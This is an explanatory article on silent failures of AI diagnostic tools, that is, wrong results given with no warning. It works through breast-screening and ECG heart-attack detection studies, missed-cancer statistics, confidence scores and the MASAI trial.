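# Silent Failures of AI Diagnostic Tools and the Ethics of Relying on Them

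## What is a silent failure in an AI diagnostic tool?

An AI diagnostic tool is software that assesses whether a patient has a certain disease from medical data, most often an image such as a mammogram (a breast X-ray) or a heart trace (an electrocardiogram, or ECG). Hospitals and screening programmes use these tools to look for conditions including breast cancer, lung nodules, bleeding in the brain, weak hearts and eye disease. Both the tools and doctors make mistakes. Knowable Magazine puts the average error rate of humans reading diagnostic images at 3 to 5%, or about 40 million errors a year worldwide.

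A silent failure is a wrong result that comes with no warning, so everybody acts on it as if it were right. If the tool wrongly reports "no disease", the patient goes home and the clinic closes the case. Many other failures are easy to see. When the software crashes or rejects a blurred scan, somebody repeats the test.

### From a scan to a result

Most diagnostic tools are classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes such as "cancer" and "no cancer". They usually use a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers run previously diagnosed cases through the network, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit the diagnoses, without anyone writing rules for what a tumour looks like.

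Bachtiger, Petri and colleagues (2022), in *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence*, tested a network of this kind on 1,050 patients in London. The Mayo Clinic had trained it on 35,970 ECGs, each paired with an ultrasound scan of the heart. The scan supplied the correct answer, which was the patient's ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves it with each beat. A value of 40% or lower points to a form of heart failure that has effective treatments. In use, the network receives only an ECG, in this study a ten-second recording from a stethoscope with electrodes. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the ejection fraction is 40% or lower.

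An AI diagnostic tool can process its input in two stages. *International evaluation of an artificial intelligence–powered electrocardiogram model* describes a network for detecting heart attacks caused by a blocked coronary artery. The network's first layers pick out features of the trace in each lead (one electrical view of the heart), and its last layers combine the features from all the leads.

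Someone has to choose the threshold score above which a patient's result is positive. *Deep learning augmented ECG analysis to identify biomarker-defined myocardial injury* describes an ECG network that predicts a raised blood level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. With the threshold low enough to flag 80% of the patients with raised troponin, the network correctly cleared 61.9% of the others. With the threshold high enough to clear 80% of the others, it flagged only 61.4% of the patients with raised troponin. So the number of cases a tool misses depends partly on how many false alarms someone decided to accept.

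### Twelve missed cancers among 9,455 clear results

Comparing a tool's result with the patient's actual condition gives four possible outcomes. If the tool flags a patient, the result is a true positive when the patient has the disease and a false positive when they don't. If the tool clears a patient, the result is a true negative when the patient doesn't have the disease and a false negative when they do.

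Two of the usual measures are sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. But a patient who gets a result does not know whether she has the disease, so she needs a predictive value. The positive predictive value is the share of "disease" results that are correct, and the negative predictive value is the share of "no disease" results that are correct.

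Suppose a screening programme tests 10,000 people, of whom 60 have cancer, with a tool whose sensitivity is 80% and whose specificity is 95%.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result: suspicious | 48 | 497 | 545 |
| Result: clear | 12 | 9,443 | 9,455 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The tool finds 48 of the 60 cancers and misses 12. Of the 9,455 clear results, 9,443 are correct, so the negative predictive value is 99.87%. This figure makes the tool look slightly better than it is, because 9,940 of the 10,000 people have no cancer and a machine that cleared everybody would score 99.4%. A clear result from the tool lowers a person's chance of having cancer from 1 in 167 to about 1 in 788.

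Most of the 545 suspicious results are wrong (the positive predictive value is about 9%), but they lead to further tests that separate the 48 people with cancer from the 497 without it. This process causes anxiety and sometimes a needless biopsy. The twelve people with missed cancers get no further tests, because they receive the same letter as the 9,443 people who were correctly cleared. Finding them would mean examining all 9,455 again, which is the work the tool was meant to save.

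These numbers are close to real ones. In the studies that *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reviews, screening found cancer in 0.64% to 0.71% of women. The share was as high as 1.22% in studies that also counted interval cancers, which are found after a negative screening result and before the next screening is due. *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader* reports a sensitivity of 72.38% and a specificity of 92.86% for one breast-screening tool, and cites 89.7% and 96.5% for another.

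Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, did the same calculation with data from real patients. They took 114,229 past mammograms from one American centre, 864 of them from women who received a cancer diagnosis within a year, and scored each with Mirai, an open-source network that estimates one-year cancer risk. They then simulated a policy in which radiologists did not read mammograms scoring at or below a chosen cut-off. A cut-off of 0.20 removed 85,220 mammograms from the radiologists' workload, 223 of them with cancer. A stricter cut-off of 0.05 removed 41,127, 49 of them with cancer. The negative predictive values were 99.74% and 99.88%, respectively.

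Radiologists had read all these mammograms in ordinary care and missed 148 of the 864 cancers, including 82 of the 223 that the tool would miss at the looser cut-off and 19 of the 49 it would miss at the stricter one. The tool would therefore add 141 missed cancers at the looser cut-off and 30 at the stricter one. It might add fewer if radiologists with a shorter list catch cancers that they would otherwise overlook, but Bernstein and colleagues had to assume a rate for that because nobody has measured it.

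### An exact definition

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, study the classifier together with a confidence scoring function, which gives each prediction a number meant to indicate how likely it is to be right. The simplest such function reuses the classifier's own output, so if the score for cancer is 0.03, the confidence in "no cancer" is 0.97. As Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) explain in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, the system then compares the confidence with a separate threshold. It accepts the prediction if the confidence is high enough and otherwise defers, meaning it passes the case to a human.

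Bungert and colleagues define a silent failure as a case in which the classifier is wrong and the confidence score does not flag the error. Let *y* be the true diagnosis, *ŷ* the predicted one, *c* the confidence and *t* the threshold below which the system defers. A silent failure is then a case with *ŷ* ≠ *y* and *c* ≥ *t*.

In one of their examples, they trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions, holding back the images from one cancer centre to test it on. Some malignant lesions from that centre were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data, which made them look much like benign lesions. The classifier labelled them benign with high confidence.

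On this definition, a false positive can also be a silent failure if a tool labels a harmless mole malignant with high confidence. Bungert and colleagues use "false negative" for any error that the confidence score fails to catch, whether the diagnosis was positive or negative. A missed disease is more worrying because an all-clear result prompts no further test. A tool with no confidence score cannot flag doubt. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) call this an "unsafe failure mode". In their example, the software returns "low risk" even though some of the patient's data is missing, and the clinician cannot see how little data supports the answer. They would prefer the software to make no prediction in such cases.

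An honest confidence score does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the tool in the worked example attached a confidence of 99.87% to every clear result. The score would be perfectly calibrated, meaning that it matched how often the tool was right, but the twelve cancers would still be missed. To flag them, the tool would have to score those twelve results lower than the other clear results, and none of the scoring methods that Bungert and colleagues tested could reliably prevent silent failures.

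The distance between a prediction and the clinical cut-off can also serve as an alarm, as a confidence score does. Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) use this distance in *Loud or Silent?*. Suppose a patient's true ejection fraction is 35%, below the 40% cut-off for referral. An estimate of 42% is wrong, but they call the failure loud because the estimate is close enough to the cut-off to prompt a second look. An estimate of 60% is a silent failure because it looks like a healthy heart.

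### Model, clinic and records

All of this covers only the software, but harm happens later. In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Sebin (2026) trace an error from a weakness in the data or design to the tool's output, then to what clinicians do with that output, to a decision about tests or treatment, and finally to injury. Somebody may stop the error at any point before then, so it matters whether a failure is silent in the model, the clinic or the records.

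At the level of the model, a failure is silent when a wrong output carries no warning. A refusal does alert the operator. In the London study by Bachtiger and colleagues, a phone app displayed a notice whenever an ECG recording was too poor to interpret, so the operator knew there was no answer yet. At the best position on the chest, the recording was good enough in 979 of the 1,050 patients. Sensitivity on the recordings that passed the quality check was 84.8%, so about 15 in every 100 patients with a low ejection fraction got a negative result from a recording that the app had marked as adequate.

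In the clinic, a failure is silent when no clinician catches it. If a tool misses a tumour without warning, but a radiologist sees it on the screen, overrules the tool and sends the patient for a biopsy, the failure is not silent. Noticing a crash takes no such alertness, because a blank screen stops the work. Sebin and Sebin cite a review of 1,469 patient visits at Kenyan clinics that used a language model for advice. Reviewers judged the advice actively harmful in 115 visits, and in 67 of those it reached the final notes.

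A failure is silent when nothing in the records shows that it happened. When a tool misses a cancer, the patient's file shows a normal result, with no error log like the one a crash would leave. The miss comes to light only if the cancer appears later and somebody compares the diagnosis with the old scan and notes that a tool had cleared it. Bernstein and colleagues could count missed cancers only because they limited their study to women with at least twelve months of follow-up in the same health system. Their figures would not include a cancer that another hospital found after a woman moved away. Sebin and Sebin point out that reports to regulators give the number of incidents but not the number of times the device was used, so they cannot be used to calculate an incident rate.

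An error that a radiologist catches is a near miss. When the model doesn't flag an error, clinicians don't notice it and the records don't reveal it, the error harms the patient and the tool stays in use, unchanged, for similar patients.

### Where the tool sits in care

How much stands between an error and the patient depends mainly on the job that the hospital gives the tool.

Triage software sorts the queue of scans waiting to be read. AuntMinnie's *CureMetrix wins FDA nod for mammo AI triage software* describes a typical product, which lets radiologists put suspicious mammograms at the top of their list. If the software misses a cancer, that mammogram falls lower on the list. A radiologist still reads it, but later and perhaps with less suspicion.

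When AI software acts as a second reader, it gives an opinion alongside a human's. In Europe two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how German programmes added AI to this process in a study of more than 460,000 women. The tool marked some mammograms as confidently normal and others as confidently suspicious, and gave no prediction when it was not confident. The radiologists can still catch the tool's errors, but not reliably, because people tend to accept a machine's output and stop looking for contrary evidence (automation bias).

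In rule-out, software reports a scan as normal without a radiologist reading it. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced the first CE mark, the certificate a medical device needs for sale in the European Union, for software that does this with screening mammograms. The product is called Autonomous Triage, although it does rule-out. Every mammogram that the software does not class as clearly normal still goes to [at least one radiologist](#), according to MedTech Dive.

 

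If Vara's software clears a woman who has cancer, no safeguard catches the error that day. Vara's monitoring system tracks each site's cancer detection rate, recall rate and equipment, and returns the site to full reading by radiologists when the figures leave set limits. This should catch a tool that is getting worse, but one missed cancer will not push a site with ordinary figures outside those limits, so the woman depends on her next screening or on noticing a lump. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, adds that the certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms, and that the company's headline study tested a different mode of use. Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt the product immediately.

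Consumers can use diagnostic tools without a clinician. Someone photographs a mole or records a heart trace with a watch, reads "no signs of disease" and decides alone whether to see a doctor. Regulation may also be limited. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often does not expect to review software for general wellness or self-management before it is sold. The examples are weight logging and medication reminders, which are quite different from diagnosing cancer, but developers make the initial judgement about whether their product falls into this category.

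### How common the tools are in 2026

*The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts more than 1,600 AI-based devices with FDA authorisation as of September. By MedTech Dive's count, the agency authorised 331 of them in 2025, more than in any earlier year. About three-quarters are for radiology.

Figures for how widely AI diagnostic tools are used are less complete than figures for authorisation. Vara reports that more than 60% of Germany's organised breast screening uses its software, which amounts to over 250,000 screenings a month, although Constantin found that the company's market-share figures differ between three of its documents. Evidence that the tools benefit patients is scarcer still. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals for studies of every AI device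 that the FDA had cleared by early December 2025, and found three devices for which anyone had studied outcomes such as deaths, illness or hospital readmissions.

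## What happens when an AI tool misses a cancer?

When an AI tool wrongly clears a mammogram and no radiologist catches the error, the woman gets an all-clear letter and no further tests. If she notices a lump a few months later, she may put off seeing a doctor because of the letter. The tumour can grow and spread, usually to the lymph nodes under the arm first and then to other organs. A small tumour that has not spread often needs only surgery and radiotherapy. A larger one, or one that has reached the lymph nodes, is more likely to require chemotherapy or removal of the whole breast, and more likely to kill her.

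### What the delay costs

*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a Swedish randomised trial of further testing after a negative mammogram. Fredrik Strand and colleagues used software to pick out 1,315 women who had negative mammograms but a high predicted risk of cancer, and compared those who had an MRI scan with those who did not. Over 27 months, they counted interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes, and found a combined rate of 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it. These women were at unusually high risk, so the average woman with a clear mammogram has much less to lose by going without further tests. The figures also describe how advanced the cancers were and do not measure deaths.

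Estimates of the effect on survival come from patients who already had a diagnosis but waited for treatment. The ASCO Post's *Delays in Breast Cancer Surgery Could Raise Mortality Risk for Certain Subtypes* cites a 2020 review of 34 studies, in which Hanna and colleagues found that each four-week delay in treatment raised the risk of death by 6 to 8% in several types of solid tumour. *Breast cancer surgery delays tied to higher upstaging, faster tumor growth* (Moura, 2025) describes an analysis of more than a million breast cancer patients, in which tumours were more likely to have grown, spread to the lymph nodes or reached a higher stage with each month between diagnosis and surgery.

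A missed cancer can delay diagnosis by much more than a month. Radiologists at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore have used an AI tool called Transpara in routine screening since March 2024. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) followed 24,427 of the women screened there. Eighteen were diagnosed with cancer within a year of a negative result, after a median of 239 days, or about 34 weeks. If the risk of death rose by 6 to 8% every four weeks for that long, it would end up 1.6 to 1.9 times as high.

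That calculation is only a rough guide, because nobody has measured the effect directly. Patients who wait a long time for surgery often have other illnesses, which makes the delay look more harmful than it is. A tumour too small to see on a mammogram may also take months to become dangerous. But the patients in the delay studies knew they had cancer and were under a doctor's care, unlike a woman with a false all-clear.

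### How a missed cancer comes to light

In eight of the eighteen Johns Hopkins cases, the cancer had grown into a lump that could be felt. Nine cancers were found on MRI scans that the women were having anyway because of their high risk, and one was found by chance on a chest scan. So half of these cancers were found within a year through MRI scans that most women do not get. Other women have to wait for a symptom or their next screening.

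If a missed cancer grows slowly, the next screening may find it, and the programme then records a success. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google tool on old mammograms from 115,973 women in Britain, where screening takes place every three years. Doctors had diagnosed 336 interval cancers in these women before the next screening round, which found another 789. The tool flagged the earlier mammogram for about a quarter of those 789 cancers, and in just over half of these cases it marked the exact spot, which suggests that some of the cancers were already visible. Other missed cancers are never found because the woman dies of something else first.

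Even when a missed cancer is discovered, it is hard to attribute to the tool. The tumour may not have been visible at the time, and a radiologist has usually cleared the same image. The hospital may no longer have the tool's output. Ambinder and colleagues excluded 2,871 of 27,298 mammograms because of missing data, and mention technical problems that made some AI results unavailable. Running the tool on the old image again does not reliably show what it originally reported if the manufacturer has updated it since.

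A tool can also give a warning but mark the wrong place. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 57-year-old Norwegian woman who attended screening in 2018. A year later, doctors diagnosed an invasive cancer 18 mm across. In 2025, three radiologists reviewed the 2018 images and judged the tumour obvious. The researchers also ran a recent version of Transpara on the images. It gave a score of 8 out of 10, or intermediate risk, but marked the wrong part of the breast. If the clinic had used the tool in 2018, the score would have counted as a warning, but a radiologist who followed the mark would have looked in the wrong place.

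The number of cancers an AI tool misses depends on whether researchers count a cancer as detected when the tool flags the exam but doesn't mark the tumour. Transpara's overall score flagged 188 of the 205 cancers at Johns Hopkins, but the tool marked the tumour itself in only 175.

### Counting interval cancers

Screening programmes mainly measure their misses by counting interval cancers. This requires only a list of who attended and a register of later diagnoses, without re-examining old images. But the result depends on how long the researchers keep counting. The rate was 0.7 per 1,000 women at Johns Hopkins, which counted for one year, and 1.5 per 1,000 in the Norwegian programme, which counts for two. Among the British women, with three years between screenings, it was 2.9 per 1,000. Because these periods differ, the fourfold gap between the British and American rates does not show that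 British radiologists miss four times as many cancers.

A bigger problem is that many interval cancers were not visible at screening. Moshina and colleagues had their three radiologists review the images of 46 interval cancers. The radiologists found an obvious tumour in 8 cases (17%). In 10 they found subtle signs that would not necessarily have justified further tests, and in 9 only non-specific signs. In the other 19 (41%), nothing at the site of the cancer called for action. Doctors had diagnosed 17 of those 19 more than a year after screening, as one would expect if the tumours grew in the meantime.

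*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in Switzerland, where 82 of 119 interval cancers had no visible signs on the screening mammogram, even in retrospect. The distinction between "missed" and "not visible" is uncertain, though. The Norwegian reviewers knew where each cancer was, which makes faint signs easier to see. Moshina and colleagues also cite a systematic review in which the share of interval cancers due to reader error ranged from 4 to 40%.

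Interval cancers that were not visible at screening tend to be more aggressive than those that radiologists missed. Comparing the survival of women with interval cancers to that of women whose cancers were found at screening would therefore exaggerate the harm of missing a cancer. Many interval cancers are dangerous because they grow fast, and no reader could have caught them earlier on a mammogram.

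The count therefore includes cancers that nobody could have seen and leaves out missed cancers that the next screening finds. A large randomised trial solves the first problem, because cancers that nobody could have seen should be about equally common in both groups. A difference in the number of interval cancers then reflects how well each group's mammograms were read.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the first completed trial of this kind for AI. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report its main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and they analysed 105,915 of them.

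In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores and, for scores of 8 or higher, the tool's marks on suspicious areas. About 90% of the mammograms in the AI group had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

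| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of the less favourable subtypes | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues wrote that the study was "not powered to show superiority", as Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. The evidence is therefore weaker than some news coverage suggested.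 Several reports described the result as a 12% reduction, and Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* called it the first time that AI had improved outcomes for breast cancer patients.

They had designed it as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. Before looking at the results, they set the largest loss they would tolerate at a 20% higher rate of interval cancers, or about 35 extra cases per 100,000 women based on the standard group's rate. AI-supported screening passed because the top of the confidence interval, 1.18, was below 1.20. Non-inferiority is a reasonable standard for a method that saves nearly half of the radiologists' reading work, but meeting it does not show that fewer women were harmed.

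The difference in sensitivity is statistically clearer (p = 0.031), and it held across age groups and levels of breast density. It came from invasive cancers. For in-situ cancers, which have not yet grown into the surrounding tissue, sensitivity was 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without, according to Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Even with AI support, screening missed about one in five of the cancers that surfaced before the next round. The trial covered only one country, one AI tool, one make of mammography machine and one round of screening. The Spanish radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez, writing for Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), adds that the readers were moderately to highly experienced, so less experienced readers might do worse with the same tool.

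A radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial, which is its most important limit as evidence about silent failures. When the tool wrongly gave a woman a low score, her mammogram got no second reader and perhaps less attention from the first, but the tool could not clear her by itself. The trial therefore shows that one radiologist with AI support can replace two in most cases, but not what would happen if the tool cleared women alone.

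A Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), came closer to testing that. It applied two strategies to the mammograms of the same 31,301 women. One was standard double reading. In the other, no radiologist read the cases Transpara rated low-risk, which counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. It also raised the recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, from 4.8% to 5.5%, so it failed the trial's non-inferiority test on recalls.

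Radiologists read every mammogram under the standard strategy, so no woman in the Spanish trial depended on the software alone. Because the gain of one cancer per 1,000 is a net figure, the software may have cleared some cancers that the radiologists found. Neither detection rate includes cancers that both strategies missed, and only a count of interval cancers, like the one in MASAI, would reveal them.

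### Which cancers the tools miss

Researchers can study the tools' misses by running them on mammograms of women known to have cancer. RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* describes such a test at a hospital in Seoul, where Sung Eun Song and colleagues used commercial software on 1,097 invasive cancers. The software missed 14% of them, or about 154. Radiologists judged 62% of the missed cancers "actionable", meaning the mammogram showed enough to justify further tests. The software was more likely to miss tumours that were small, low-grade, in dense tissue or outside the usual areas of the breast. Radiologists had also missed about a third of the cancers the software missed, so a human reader would have corrected the tool on the other two-thirds.

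Another study found a miss rate more than twice as high. According to EMJ's *MRI method finds breast cancer cases missed by AI*, an AI system missed 127 cancers among 414 women, or 30.7%, again mostly when the breasts were dense or the tumour was small. A cancer counted as detected only if the system scored it as suspicious and located it correctly.

The miss rate also depends on the threshold. At Johns Hopkins, Transpara rated each mammogram as low, intermediate or elevated risk. If only "elevated" counts as a warning, it missed 107 of the 205 cancers. If "intermediate" counts too, it missed 17 but flagged more than a third of the women without cancer. The radiologists found 9 of those 17 cancers and missed the other 8. Transpara rated 14,984 women as low risk, and about 1 in 880 of them had cancer.

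The tool and radiologists miss only some of the same cancers. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second of two radiologists with the Google tool. One radiologist and the tool together found 231 cancers that two radiologists had missed, but missed 40 that two radiologists had found, 35 of them high-risk. The switch would therefore help many more women than it harmed, but the women harmed would not be the ones helped, and whether that is fair is an ethical question.

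Tools also miss most of the cancers that radiologists miss. The Google tool flagged 25% of the British interval cancers. RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* reports that another algorithm might have prevented up to a third. In routine use at Johns Hopkins, Transpara marked the tumour in only 3 of the 18 interval cancers. This number is low partly because a radiologist who saw a correct mark would often have acted on it, so the cancer would not have become an interval cancer.

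Some researchers consider the tools' misses fairly harmless. *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) describes a study of more than 31,000 screening examinations at the University of California, Los Angeles. The cancers that Transpara missed were mostly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, even microscopically. Iris Chen and colleagues concluded that radiologists can probably trust its low-risk results without harming patients, but they limited this conclusion to annual screening. A missed tumour has two years to grow before the next mammogram in Norway, and three years in Britain.

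Most of this evidence concerns breast cancer because screening programmes invite the same women back on a schedule and can compare later diagnoses with earlier images. Harm to patients is harder to estimate from the evidence on skin cancer. For example, Bungert and colleagues' classifier labelled some malignant lesions benign, but the lesions came from test images, so no patient went untreated because of these errors.

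### False alarms and overdiagnosis

Flagging more women to avoid missing cancers also causes harm. False positives lead to anxiety and extra tests, and *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* notes that women who have had one are less likely to attend their next screening. These women are also at higher long-term risk of breast cancer, so a false positive can contribute to a late diagnosis years later.

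Whether AI increases false alarms depends on who makes the final decision. In MASAI, where radiologists made it, specificity was the same with and without the tool. After Denmark's national programme introduced AI-assisted double reading, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of screenings and detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000. In the Los Angeles study, radiologists recalled 7.2% of women who had standard digital mammograms. Using the tool alone would have meant recalling 14%, or 41.8% if intermediate scores also led to recall.

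The burden is also uneven. At Johns Hopkins, 2.7% of the women without cancer had an elevated score, compared with about 6% of those with previous breast surgery or a metal clip left by an earlier biopsy.

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms in a woman's lifetime. It differs from a false positive because she does have cancer. She may have surgery, radiotherapy or drugs that she did not need, and neither she nor her doctor can find out, because successful treatment looks the same whether or not it was necessary. Like a missed cancer, overdiagnosis leaves no sign in her records, so researchers can detect it only by comparing groups.

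The MASAI trial defined sensitivity as the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the number of interval cancers. With 82 interval cancers and a sensitivity of 80.5%, the AI group must have had about 338 cancers found at screening. The same calculation gives about 262 for the standard group. AI-supported screening therefore found about 76 more cancers but had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the rise in sensitivity came from the extra detections.

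Because the women were assigned to groups at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Yet before the next screening, about 65 more cancers were diagnosed in the AI group than in the standard group. Some of these were probably found early, so treatment could start sooner, and others may have been overdiagnosed. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told AuntMinnie that the team plans to study the next screening round. If the AI group has fewer cancers in that round, many of the extra ones were found early. If both groups have the same number, the extra cancers were either overdiagnosed or so slow-growing that they would have taken more than one round to appear.

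## What happens when an AI tool misses heart disease?

A missed heart attack can do most of its damage within hours, whereas a missed breast cancer usually grows for months before anybody finds it. In the most urgent kind of heart attack, called an occlusion myocardial infarction, a clot blocks one of the coronary arteries that supply the heart muscle, and the muscle beyond the clot starts to die. Doctors can reopen the artery by threading a thin tube into it and inflating a balloon at the blockage, but dead muscle does not grow back. A patient treated late is more likely to die or to be left with a weak heart.

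The standard way to see a blocked artery is angiography, in which a cardiologist injects dye into the coronary arteries and films them with X-rays. It is invasive and needs a specialised room and team, so a hospital does it immediately only when it has strong evidence of a blockage. That evidence usually comes from an ECG, which takes about ten seconds to record.

### The ECG and the ST-elevation criteria

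An ECG records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the chest and limbs. A standard ECG has twelve leads, or views of the heart. Each heartbeat produces a sharp spike as the main pumping chambers contract, then a fairly flat stretch called the ST segment, then a rounded bump called the T wave as the muscle resets. When a blocked artery injures the heart muscle, the ST segment often rises in the leads that face the injury.

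The standard criteria require the ST segment to rise by at least 1 mm on the printed trace in two neighbouring leads. But for two leads on the front of the chest, the threshold is 1.5 mm for women, 2 mm for men aged 40 or over and 2.5 mm for younger men. A patient who meets the criteria has an ST-elevation infarction and should go straight to angiography. Other patients wait for blood tests for troponin, the marker of heart damage. The result often takes more than an hour, and the level can still be low soon after the pain starts.

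Many blocked arteries do not meet the ST-elevation criteria. Early on, an unusually tall T wave may be the only sign. None of the twelve leads directly faces the back of the heart, so a blockage there may not raise the ST segment in any of them. Thickened heart muscle and some electrical faults in the heart distort the trace so much that the criteria do not apply. *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Cooper, Genova and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled estimate that the criteria detect only 43.6% of blocked arteries. Most patients whose blockages the criteria miss receive a diagnosis of non-ST-elevation infarction, which doctors treat less urgently. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* (Choi, Seyam and colleagues, 2026), a quarter to a third of people with that diagnosis have a blocked artery.

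### A delay of hours

Lindow, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, applied the commercial AI tool Queen of Hearts to old ECGs from 24,511 people seen for chest pain at five Swedish emergency departments. Of these people, 467 had a blocked artery. The patients whose ECGs the tool flagged had waited a median of 2.8 hours for angiography, and those whose ECGs it cleared had waited 19 hours.

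Nobody had used the tool on these patients at the time, so it cannot have caused the delay. More likely, the ECGs that the tool misread were also hard for doctors to read, or the patients looked less ill. Either explanation is discouraging for a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the tool's misses, because doctors were also slow to diagnose these patients.

*International evaluation of an artificial intelligence–powered electrocardiogram model* links late treatment of a blocked artery without ST elevation to about twice the risk of death, in both the short and the long term. Delay probably does not explain all of the added risk, because Choi and colleagues describe mortality as higher than in patients whose arteries were not blocked, and those patients had milder disease to begin with.

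Doctors tend to discover a missed heart attack much sooner than a missed cancer. The patient is often still in the emergency department when the troponin result arrives or a second ECG looks different from the first. Even the Swedish patients whom the tool would have missed had a median wait of less than a day, compared with about eight months for the interval cancers at Johns Hopkins.

The error is easier to overlook than the heart attack because the records show an infarction that doctors diagnosed and treated. In the Swedish study, 44% of the patients with a blocked artery had an official diagnosis of non-ST-elevation infarction, for which a wait of many hours looks normal. The physical evidence can also disappear, because many arteries that are blocked during the ECG have reopened by the time of angiography.

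If the patient dies, the death certificate can correctly give a heart attack as the cause, and nobody has an obvious reason to ask whether a misread ECG delayed treatment. Twenty-two of the Swedish patients died within three days without having angiography. Lindow and colleagues had to review these patients' ECGs to judge whether an artery had been blocked, and concluded that one had been in 15 cases. A hospital would not normally do this after a death from a known disease.

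### How many patients the tools wrongly clear

The *International evaluation of an artificial intelligence–powered electrocardiogram model* tested the model behind Queen of Hearts on past ECGs from 2,263 episodes of suspected heart attack in Belgium and the United States. In 489 of these episodes, an artery was blocked or needed urgent reopening. The model missed 95 of them (19%), the ST-elevation criteria missed 330 (67%), and two doctors with special expertise in reading ECGs missed 132 (27%).

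The model did better than the criteria partly because its threshold allowed more false alarms, 111 against 41. At a higher threshold that matched the criteria's specificity, it missed 167 blocked arteries, still about half as many as the criteria missed.

The model caught 56 of the 132 cases that the experts missed, so both missed the other 76. If all these counts use the same ECGs, the experts caught only 19 of the model's 95 misses. The errors of radiologists and software overlapped much less in the Korean breast cancer study. The same two experts had labelled some of the ECGs used to develop the model, so it may have learned to make the same mistakes, which could explain the larger overlap here. Both experts hold shares in Powerful Medical, the company that makes the model.

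The tool did much worse in the Swedish emergency departments, where it missed 224 of the 467 blocked arteries (48%). Ambulance crews had already taken many patients with obvious ST elevation straight to specialist care, so the emergency departments saw the harder cases. Lindow and colleagues also used only each patient's first ECG.

The ST-elevation criteria did even worse, missing 360, but this comparison may overstate the AI tool's advantage because software measured the ST segments, and software tends to find smaller shifts than humans do. Adding views calculated from the same twelve leads and special rules for distorted traces raised the criteria's sensitivity from 23% to 41% and lowered their specificity from 98% to 95%. Hospitals could therefore get some of the benefit without a neural network.

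Queen of Hearts gives each ECG a score from 0 to 1 and counts anything above 0.50 as positive. It gave 0.49 to the ECG of a 62-year-old man with a blocked artery, although the ECG met the ST-elevation criteria and the older software flagged a possible heart attack. A doctor who saw only "negative" would not have known how close the score was to the cutoff, and might have looked again if shown the number.

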